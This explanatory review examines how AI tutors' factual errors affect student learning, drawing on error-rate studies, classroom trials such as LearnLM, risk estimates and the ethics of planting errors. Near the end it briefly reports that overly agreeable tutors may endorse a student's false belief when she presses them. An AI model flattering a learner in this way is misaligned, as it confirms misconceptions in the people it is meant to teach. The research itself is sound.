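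Across many experiments, the average benefit of studying erroneous examples is small. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and Narciss, 2025) combined 177 results from 42 papers that compared erroneous examples with correct ones or with problem solving. The average advantage was 0.136 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It was larger when students were given an explanation of the error or prompted to explain it themselves.

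In an experiment with 153 medical students, Stark, Kopp and Fischer varied whether the example cases contained errors and whether students received detailed feedback or only the correct result. Errors helped students acquire diagnostic knowledge mainly when the feedback was detailed. Students may also need to learn how to analyse an error. In *Learning from errors?*, a study of medical statistics, students who were trained to explain erroneous examples before doing so averaged 77.5 on the final exam, against 72.5 for those who explained them without training.

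Even well-designed errors may be no better than good correct examples. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) found larger benefits in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones. Other differences between the studies may explain this result, but it gives schools no reason to prefer a tutor that makes mistakes.

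### Students who grade ChatGPT's answers

In an algorithms course at Purdue University, students studied real errors made by an AI. Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, analysed results for 220 students. Each of six homework assignments ended with an exercise so hard that GPT-4o consistently failed it in advance tests. About half the students solved the exercise themselves. The others submitted it to ChatGPT and graded the solution, explaining any serious errors. The groups swapped roles halfway through the course.

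Nobody told the graders that the solution was wrong, but the instructions asked them to check it and point out any bug. This makes the exercise closer to ordinary chatbot use than the decimal lessons were, though students who ask a chatbot for help are seldom graded on finding its mistakes.

Grading had no detectable effect on exam results. A 15-point question on the final exam required the same idea as an earlier exercise. Students who had graded ChatGPT's attempt at that exercise averaged 5.4 points, and those who had solved it averaged 5.8. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was about −1.7 to 1.0 points. It would probably be wider if it accounted for Dickey's team assigning whole study groups rather than individuals. A matching midterm question was too hard to be informative, since more than half of the students scored zero. The exercise was worth only a tenth of each assignment,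 so a large effect on overall exam scores was unlikely.

Students' exam answers could show more than their scores do about whether grading a flawed solution taught them to avoid its errors or to repeat them. In one exercise, students had to find the longest amusement park ride they could build from spare parts. ChatGPT failed to sort the parts first, and often stored its intermediate results in a one-dimensional table when the problem needed two dimensions. The related midterm question also required sorting and a table with several dimensions. Compared with students who had solved the exercise themselves, fewer of those who graded ChatGPT's solution should have left out the sorting if they had learned to avoid its errors, and more if they had absorbed them. Markers could check for the missing sorting step even in answers that scored zero.

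Dickey and colleagues suggest that, besides diagnosing errors, students could find the first invalid step, build a case in which the algorithm fails, and then repair the algorithm. These tasks would take students from noticing that something is wrong to understanding why.

### Computer agents that disagree

Learners can also notice an error because someone contradicts it. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning*, D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues (2014) ran two experiments in which people discussed scientific reasoning with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. According to Nicholson's *Confusion Helps Us Learn*, the characters discussed possible flaws in a scientific study and sometimes made incorrect or contradictory statements. Learners then had to decide which opinion had more scientific merit.

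Richey and colleagues' summary of the results says that the contradictions helped only learners who seemed confused by them. Signs of confusion in learners' behaviour predicted learning, but their own reports of confusion did not. This suggests that a tutor can't tell who is benefiting from a contradiction just by asking learners whether they are confused.

However, the researchers could control which learners saw contradictions, but not which learners became confused. The confused learners may simply have been paying more attention, as may students who notice a chatbot's error.

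In her dissertation, Lehman used the same kind of contradiction to test ways of helping confused learners. Whether learners resolved their confusion depended partly on how much effort they put in, and they learned when the help gave them a chance to stop and think about the concept. A student rushing through homework with a chatbot may not stop to do this.

Lehman, D'Mello and Graesser also studied false feedback, where the computer misjudges learners' answers. This is closer to a tutor's error, since a learner can be right and be told she is wrong. But the researchers supplied explanatory texts to help people resolve the confusion, and they expected little learning from students who lacked the motivation, ability or support to resolve it. A chatbot that wrongly rejects a correct answer will probably go on to give reasons for the rejection.

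### An AI peer that students knew was fallible

A physics study comes closest to showing that an AI tutor's errors are harmless. Weijers, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Intuition to Understanding*, recruited 165 students from an introductory university course and analysed results for 141. The students took a test modelled on the Force Concept Inventory, explained their reasoning on questions they had got wrong, talked to an AI (again GPT-4o), and then took the original inventory. The treatment group discussed the questions they had got wrong with the AI, while the control group discussed historical figures in physics.

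| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Discussed their mistakes (70 students) | 50.7% | 73.2% |
| Discussed physics history (71 students) | 51.5% | 62.7% |

The researchers told students to treat the AI as a peer who could get up to 40% of questions wrong. The treatment group finished 10.5 points ahead (p = 0.001), which is good evidence that these conversations taught physics. But because the control group had no physics lesson from the AI, the result doesn't show whether the AI's errors helped or harmed learning. To isolate the effect of the errors, the researchers would need another group that had the same conversations with the errors removed.

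The 40% figure also overstates how often GPT-4o was wrong in the conversations. It got about 41% of the test questions wrong when it answered them unaided, using written descriptions of the diagrams. But when it talked to students, its instructions included the correct answer to the question being discussed. Physics graduate students who read all 822 conversations judged that it explained the key concept inaccurately in 11% of them. About 20% contained at least one definitely incorrect statement.

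Weijers and colleagues compared conversations within the treatment group. Students did about equally well on the final test question about a key concept whether the AI had explained that concept clearly or inaccurately. The researchers suggest that thinking and talking about a concept mattered more than the explanation itself.

That may be true, but only about 93 conversations contained an inaccurate explanation of the key concept. If every conversation were independent, the margin of error on the comparison with clear explanations would be about 10 percentage points either way. It is probably larger, because the conversations came from only 70 students. The inaccurate explanations also weren't assigned at random.

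The test could also have missed harm from the inaccurate explanations. Because the AI had the correct option, many of these explanations probably gave a wrong reason for the right answer, and a student who believed that reason could still score well. Weijers and colleagues could check for this by looking at which wrong options students chose and asking students to explain their correct answers.

The graders found that the student appeared to learn the concept incorrectly in 6% of conversations, or about 51. If all of these were among the 93 with an inaccurate key explanation, slightly more than half of those explanations misled the student at the time. The graders judged only from the conversation, and Weijers and colleagues caution that this doesn't necessarily show what students retained. The final test came straight afterwards, so there is no evidence about later weeks either.

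### Errors that nobody marks

Each of these designs prompted learners to look for a problem or helped them reach the right idea. An ordinary chatbot seldom does either.

| Situation | What suggests that something is wrong | How the learner reaches the correct idea |
|---|---|---|
| Decimal lessons | A statement that the solution is wrong | She corrects it, with feedback at each step |
| Disagreeing agents | The contradiction | She weighs the two opinions |
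| Grading ChatGPT | An instruction to look for errors | She explains the error and may repair it |
| AI peer | A general warning about the AI | She discusses the question with an AI that has the answer |
| Ordinary chatbot | Often nothing | She has to find it elsewhere |

In the decimal lessons, pupils could not move on until they had corrected the error. When a trusted tutor makes an error and nothing marks it, the student has to suspect it on her own. This is especially hard when the tutor confirms a mistake the student has made. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), a paper on AI feedback in statistics, cites research by Li and colleagues in which feedback that called a wrong answer correct was harder for students to detect and harmed them.

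A simple calculation shows how much the label matters. Suppose that a share n of students notice an error, and a share r of those work out what is wrong. Let b be the average benefit to students who do both, compared with a correct explanation, and h the average harm to students who accept the error. If students who notice it but can't work it out neither gain nor lose, then

average effect = nrb − (1 − n)h

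If every student reads and believes the label, they all notice the error (n = 1) and the harm disappears. Without a label, and if the benefit b equals the harm h, the error helps on average only if n is greater than 1/(1 + r), where r is the share of those who notice the error who can work out what is wrong. If r is 60%, more than 62.5% of students have to notice the error. Even if r is 100%, more than half have to notice it. The hypothetical student who accepted 52% of a mostly reliable tutor's errors noticed only 48%, just short of that minimum.

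The real threshold depends on b and h, which nobody has measured for AI tutors. The experiments on erroneous examples suggest that b is small, at least compared with solving problems or studying correct examples. If accepting an error does more harm, more students have to notice the error.

A general warning is a poor substitute for labeling specific errors because, like constant hedging, it also applies to correct explanations. Arcos, Hausman and Storm (2023) point out in *Are you sure?* that uncertainty may encourage learners to assess information critically, but may also lead them to mistrust true information or later remember false information as true. Labeling the specific error avoids much of this problem, but a tutor that could reliably label its errors could correct them instead.

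### Evidence that a tutor's error helped

If students do well after using a faulty tutor, its errors may have made them think, or its correct explanations may have outweighed the errors. Chat logs and later tests can help distinguish these possibilities.

Students who benefit from an error should spend longer on the faulty message than other students spend on a correct version, particularly around the false step. But the extra time could also mean that they were lost. More time can also improve learning by itself, so a comparison group should spend as long on a correct explanation.

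The logs should also show students correcting the error themselves. If the tutor claims that a 95% confidence interval contains 95% of the data, a student might object that a confidence interval narrows as the sample grows, while the range containing 95% of the data wouldn't. She has noticed the conflict and used it to clarify the concept. A student who writes only "are you sure?" may have noticed something, but if the tutor then gives the right definition, the correction deserves at least some of the credit.

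The strongest evidence that a wrong explanation helps learning would be fewer target wrong answers on a delayed unaided test, including transfer questions. The delay matters because the benefit in the original decimal study appeared only after a week. The faulty explanation also has to be compared with a correct one as well as with no explanation. In the earlier example, 30% of students chose the target wrong answer after no explanation and 10% after a correct one. If 20% chose it after a faulty explanation, that explanation would be better than none, but the error itself could be credited with a benefit only if the figure were below 10%.

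Researchers could add a group that sees the same false explanation labelled as wrong. If the labelled version reduced wrong answers based on that explanation and the unlabelled version increased them, the benefit would come from knowing that the explanation is wrong. Teachers could then get the same benefit by choosing a useful mistake and marking it clearly.

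## Estimating the risk in real classrooms

Experiments with planted errors can show how one error affects the students who see it. To estimate the risk in an ordinary class, we also need to know how often students see errors. That depends on the subject, the model behind the tutor and what researchers count as an error.

### How often tutors are wrong

Most of the recent figures are for school mathematics. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) checked 1,000 tutoring replies from each of several models. GPT-5, an OpenAI model that newer models have since overtaken, made a factual error in 3.8% of its replies. The rate was 62% for GPT-4.1-nano, a much smaller OpenAI model, and 60% for TutorRL-7B, a small open model trained for tutoring. A school needs to know which model its tutoring software uses, because cheap models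 can be far less accurate than the best ones.

The 3.8% may be too low because GPT-5 judged its own replies. Language models also wrote the student solutions, and real students' work may be harder to interpret.

In December 2026, Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts* described teaching mathematics with AI as "largely accurate" but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026) reports that researchers consider the evidence base "lacking", although the UK government plans to offer AI tutors to disadvantaged students. The phrase "largely accurate" could describe an error rate of 3.8%, or one several times higher or lower.

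Older error rates were much higher. For example, Pardos and Bhandari found in 2024 that 32% of ChatGPT's worked solutions had errors. Having the model solve each problem repeatedly and keeping its most common answer cut the rate to almost zero in algebra and 13% in statistics. Learners saw only the correct solutions, so their gains don't show that students can learn safely from a tutor that is wrong a third of the time.

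For statistics, the main error rate is still the 7% that Herklotz and colleagues found in GPT-4's feedback from January 2024. Many of those 167 faulty messages could hardly have taught a misconception. Ten marked an answer of 0.3021 euros as wrong because the answer key gave 30 cents, and 34 used numbers from the wrong table. But at least 58, or 2.4% of all the messages, misdescribed a type of variable, a method or a concept. That 2.4% is probably a better starting point than 7% for estimating how many misconceptions students learned.

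AI tutors have done worse in formal logic. *The Promise and Limits of LLMs in Constructing Proofs and Hints* (2025) reports that 75% of AI-written hints were accurate across 1,050 situations that students had reached while working on proofs. Tutors can also do harm by approving a student's mistake. *TutorGym* (2025) found that none of four models from 2024 was better than chance at recognising wrong steps.

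Yasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, tested seven somewhat newer models on 516 partly finished proofs from a university course. Each model proposed a next step while acting as a student, then judged that step as a tutor. The researchers had mapped every valid step in advance, so they knew when the judgement was wrong.

| Model | Wrong steps approved | Valid but indirect steps rejected |
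|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 6% | 91% |
| Qwen 3 | 28% | 55% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29% | 39% |
| o3 | 30% | 41% |
| Mistral Large | 54% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 71% | 13% |

Llama approved few wrong steps only because it rejected nearly everything except the most direct route. All seven models were poor at telling these wrong steps from valid ones, with d′, the signal detection measure of that ability, ranging from about 0.2 for Llama to 0.9 for GPT-4.1. In one example, the simulated student started from "not (not-G and B)", cancelled the two nots and concluded "G and B". The correct conclusion is "G or not-B", but the tutor congratulated the student on applying double negation.

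A tutor would probably approve real students' mistakes less often than these rates suggest. Whatever leads a model to propose a false step presumably also makes it likely to approve that step. All seven models are also old now. But every model was shown the expert's next step when it judged the student's, so a tutor with an answer key can still approve wrong reasoning. Adding the logical rule and the earlier statements behind the expert's step made almost no difference.

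### What the LearnLM trial measured

The lowest error rate comes from the LearnLM trial, in which 165 students aged 13 to 15 used the mathematics platform Eedi at five UK schools. LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and experienced tutors checked each one before the student saw it. They sent 74.4% of the drafts unedited. According to *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, the tutors later reviewed the drafts they had changed and found five factual errors, or 0.14% of all drafts.

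The tutors had fixed all five before sending them, so no student saw a known error. The 0.14% rate includes only errors that tutors caught, because any message with an error they overlooked would have gone out unedited. The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only five cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.04% to 0.32%.

None of the five errors was likely to teach anyone a wrong concept. Two misstated the answer the student had chosen, one referred to three numbers instead of two, and one contained a stray foreign word. The fifth gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2 while asking the student how they had worked it out.

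LearnLM also had few opportunities to say anything false, because it was instructed to ask short questions without giving the answer. Its instructions included an explanation of the misconception behind each student's mistake. A general chatbot that writes three paragraphs about confidence intervals makes many more claims, and does so without such an explanation.

To test whether students could apply what they had learned elsewhere, the researchers looked at the first question of the next topic, if the student reached it the same day. Students got it right 66.2% of the time after a session with LearnLM, 60.7% after one with a human tutor and 56.2% after a pre-written hint. LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) from −1.4 to 12.4. Because tutors had removed the known errors, this result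 can't show how those errors would have affected learning.

Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger, 12-week trial of a constrained AI tutor with 1,525 students at ten UK schools. The trial should provide better evidence on learning, though not necessarily on errors.

### From errors to lasting misconceptions

A rough estimate of the risk multiplies five quantities:

lasting errors per student = explanations seen × error rate × share accepted × share taken up × share lasting

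Researchers have measured error rates in real use, but they have not measured every step from error to lasting misconception in any one group of students, so the other values below are invented. Suppose a student reads 500 explanations a year, accepts 85% of the wrong ones, takes up the wrong concept from 25% of those she accepts, and still holds half of those concepts at the end of the year.

| Error rate | Errors seen | Accepted | Taken up | Lasting |
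|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14% (LearnLM's drafts) | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| 2% (invented) | 10 | 8.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 3.8% (GPT-5 in mathematics) | 19 | 16 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 7% (GPT-4 in statistics) | 35 | 30 | 7.4 | 3.7 |

At 0.14%, a class of 30 would end the year with about two lasting errors between them. At 2%, they would have about 32.

The 25% applies only to students who accepted the error. An average effect on everyone who saw the error already accounts for the share who accepted it, so including that share in the estimate would count it twice.

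These estimates are very uncertain. If each of the five quantities could easily be half or double its assumed value, and these uncertainties are independent, their product could easily be almost five times too high or too low. The estimate of 1.1 lasting errors would then have a plausible range of about 0.2 to 5.

The assumed 500 explanations may be too many for a typical student. NSSA, a tutoring research group at Stanford, reports that students who used an AI tutoring program averaged only two to five minutes a week on it. At one explanation a minute over a 36-week school year, they would read between 72 and 180 explanations. With a 2% error rate, the estimate would fall from 1.1 lasting errors to between 0.15 and 0.4. Students who use a general chatbot every evening could read far more than 500.

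The assumed uptake may also be too high. *Turning Errors into Successes* found that neither generic nor personalised explanations reliably taught people more than showing them the correct answer. If students learn little from correct explanations, they may also learn little from wrong ones. This is weak evidence, though, because remembering a false statement can be easier than applying a correct method.

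### Why multiplying averages misleads

Multiplying averages gives the right total only if the quantities are unrelated, and they probably aren't. Errors are more common on hard topics, where students are also less able to notice them. On the other hand, students may need some understanding of a topic before they can take up an error about it. Here is an invented example in which a student reads 400 explanations of easy topics and 100 of hard ones:

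| | Easy topics | Hard topics |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.5% | 8% |
| Errors seen | 2 | 8 |
| Share accepted | 60% | 95% |
| Share of accepted errors taken up | 30% | 10% |
| Errors taken up | 0.36 | 0.76 |

The student takes up 1.1 errors in total. Across all 500 explanations, the average error rate is 2%, average acceptance is 67% and average uptake is 26%. Multiplying these averages by 500 gives 1.7 errors, which is too high. If uptake were 30% on the hard topics as well, she would take up 2.6 errors, and the same calculation would give only 2.0.

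Some students are also likely to receive more errors than others. In Munich, 137 of GPT-4's 167 faulty messages were replies to wrong answers. It made errors in about 11% of its feedback on wrong answers, compared with 2.6% on correct ones. If those rates applied to everyone, a student who got 80% of the questions wrong would see errors in 9.4% of her feedback, while a student who got 20% wrong would see them in 4.3%. A school that looks only at the average error rate could miss the higher risk to its weakest students.

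Many errors repeat the same mistake. In Munich, two mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty messages, while 13 of the 38 exam tasks produced no errors. Suppose a student sees ten errors that all make the same false claim, and she has a 21% chance of both accepting and taking up each one (85% × 25%). Multiplying 21% by ten gives an expected 2.1 errors taken up. But there is only one false idea to learn, and if the ten chances are independent, she has a 91% chance of learning it.

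If half the students in a class have read the same false explanation, they may reassure each other that it is correct. But a teacher is more likely to notice the same wrong answer on 15 homework sheets than 15 different mistakes, and can correct it in a single lesson.

The "share lasting" should account for such corrections. A laboratory experiment mostly measures forgetting, so researchers who estimate the share from one would need to reduce it further to allow for correction by teachers. A follow-up during an ordinary course already captures both forgetting and correction.

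### Errors from teachers and books

Students already learn from fallible sources, so the risk from an AI tutor should be compared with the risk from whatever they would use instead. No More Marking, an assessment company, points out that the LearnLM trial did not report how often its human tutors were wrong, and that there are no reliable data on teachers' basic errors in class. It thinks an average teacher might make one error in every thousand statements, and that textbooks and older tutoring software probably make fewer. A writer for Eedi's newsletter says that their own error rate as a classroom teacher was "considerably higher" than LearnLM's, but this is an anecdote, and Eedi has an interest in the comparison.

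The evidence on what teachers know is better. For *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning in Middle School Physical Science Classrooms* (2013), Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues gave the same 20 multiple-choice questions to 181 teachers and their 9,556 students. They also asked the teachers to identify the students' most common wrong answer to each question. On questions with one very popular wrong answer, students improved much more if their teacher could identify it than if the teacher knew only the correct answer. On the other questions, the teacher's subject knowledge alone predicted larger gains.

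These students were not randomly assigned to teachers, so some of the difference may reflect better teachers or better schools. But if recognising misconceptions matters as much as the study suggests, a tutor's rate of false statements is an incomplete measure of its quality, because an AI tutor could say nothing false and still miss a student's misconception, leaving it in place.

### Studying errors that nobody planted

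Researchers can study the errors that tutors make on their own by auditing chat logs and following what students do next. But at LearnLM's error rate, a sample of 1,000 messages would contain one or two errors on average, with a 25% chance of containing none. Finding 100 errors would take more than 70,000 messages.

An AI model can do most of this screening if people check the results. Suppose it catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct messages. In 100,000 messages with an error rate of 0.14%, it would catch 126 of the 140 errors and wrongly flag almost 2,000 correct messages. People would then have to read about 2,100 messages instead of 100,000. They should also read a random sample of the unflagged messages to estimate how many errors the model missed.

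Trusting several models because they agree is risky, since they can all make the same errors. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) makes this point about AI diagnoses of students' mistakes in tutoring transcripts. An audit can also lose a lot of data. In this study, the researchers had to discard 1,146 of the moments they had sampled (22.9%), mainly because the transcript mixed up the speakers or the software could not reliably locate the student's answer.

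Once researchers have found an error, they need a later question to check whether the student believed it. Eedi has more than 60,000 diagnostic questions in which each wrong option corresponds to a common misconception. If a tutor tells a student that longer decimals are larger, researchers can check whether she later chooses the options that match this belief. The LearnLM paper reports only whether students answered the next topic's question correctly, but the platform already selects hints based on which wrong option a student chooses, so it should be able to supply those choices too.

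The best comparison group is students who received a correct message about the same question. In Munich, GPT-4's feedback on a question about quartiles used the wrong table for about half the students, so the other half could serve as this group. But a student's answer affects the feedback she gets, so researchers should compare students who gave the same answer.

Herklotz and colleagues found that students who had all answered a multiple-choice question correctly still received quite different feedback, because language models vary their replies. Among students who submit identical answers, chance may largely determine who receives a false message. That would be almost as good as random assignment, at least for the tutor's first reply.

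Later in a conversation, whether a student receives an error depends less on chance. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026) summarises a paper which argues that overly agreeable tutors may endorse a false belief when a student presses them. A student who insists on her misconception is then more likely to receive an error and more likely to give the wrong answer later, even if the error had no effect on her. Confused students may also have longer conversations, which give the tutor more opportunities to make mistakes.

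Other problems arise after the chat. Students who give up never reach the later question, and some platforms choose each student's next questions based on her performance. Students may also hear the correct explanation in class. Researchers can reduce these problems by choosing the later questions in advance and giving them to everyone. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* reports an experiment that randomly assigned more than 6,000 middle-school students to practise with or without AI, then tested them one week later on both practised and unpractised material. A similar trial that also checked the tutor's messages for errors could link those errors to students' later answers at little extra cost.

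A single course usually has too few students to estimate the risk precisely. If 25% of the 34 students who received the faulty quartile feedback later chose a matching wrong answer, compared with 15% of 36 other students, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point difference would extend about 19 points either way. Pooling answers to the same question over several years would help. Researchers also need to link each student's feedback to later results, which the random usernames in the Munich data would make difficult. An outside party could match the records and then remove the names.

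### The ethics of planting errors

Log studies can't fully replace experiments, because researchers can't choose which errors occur or be sure that students saw them at random. But planting an error in an experiment means deliberately telling students something false, which some of them may believe.

Disclosing everything in advance would spoil the experiment, because students who know an error is coming will look for it. Researchers can instead explain that the tutor may give wrong information and that they will reveal some details of the study only at the end. The LearnLM trial had a milder version of this problem. Students consented after learning that their tutors might use AI, but the chat did not show which sessions involved it, and LearnLM was instructed not to reveal that it was a bot. The trial went through an ethics review, as any study with planted errors should. With school students,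 researchers should normally ask parents for permission too, and make it easy for students to refuse without their teacher knowing.

The choice of error matters as much as the consent form. A false claim about a topic that students will not study or use is much safer than one about material on next month's exam or the dose of a medicine. Researchers should also avoid errors that later lessons build on, and keep students from sharing the false explanation with friends outside the study.

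If students are told afterwards only that some of the material was wrong, they may not know which part, and could lose confidence in something true. The debriefing should therefore include a refutation text about the specific error, and students should then answer new questions without help. Anyone who still gives the target wrong answer should get another explanation and another test, whichever group they were in. This will also help students in the comparison group who had the misconception all along.

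People sometimes return to errors they were confident about, so a good result on the day of the debriefing may not last. Researchers should test students again a few weeks later and be ready to correct them again. Comparing group averages isn't enough to show that no harm remains. If each group has 200 students and 15% of each choose the target wrong answer, the exposed group's true rate could still be up to 7 points higher than the other group's.

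Students who drop out need the correction most, because they will miss the debriefing. Researchers can arrange in advance to send them the correction as soon as they withdraw. Log studies create a similar duty, even though the researchers did not cause the errors. If an audit finds that a tutor gave 34 students the wrong quartiles, somebody should tell those students.
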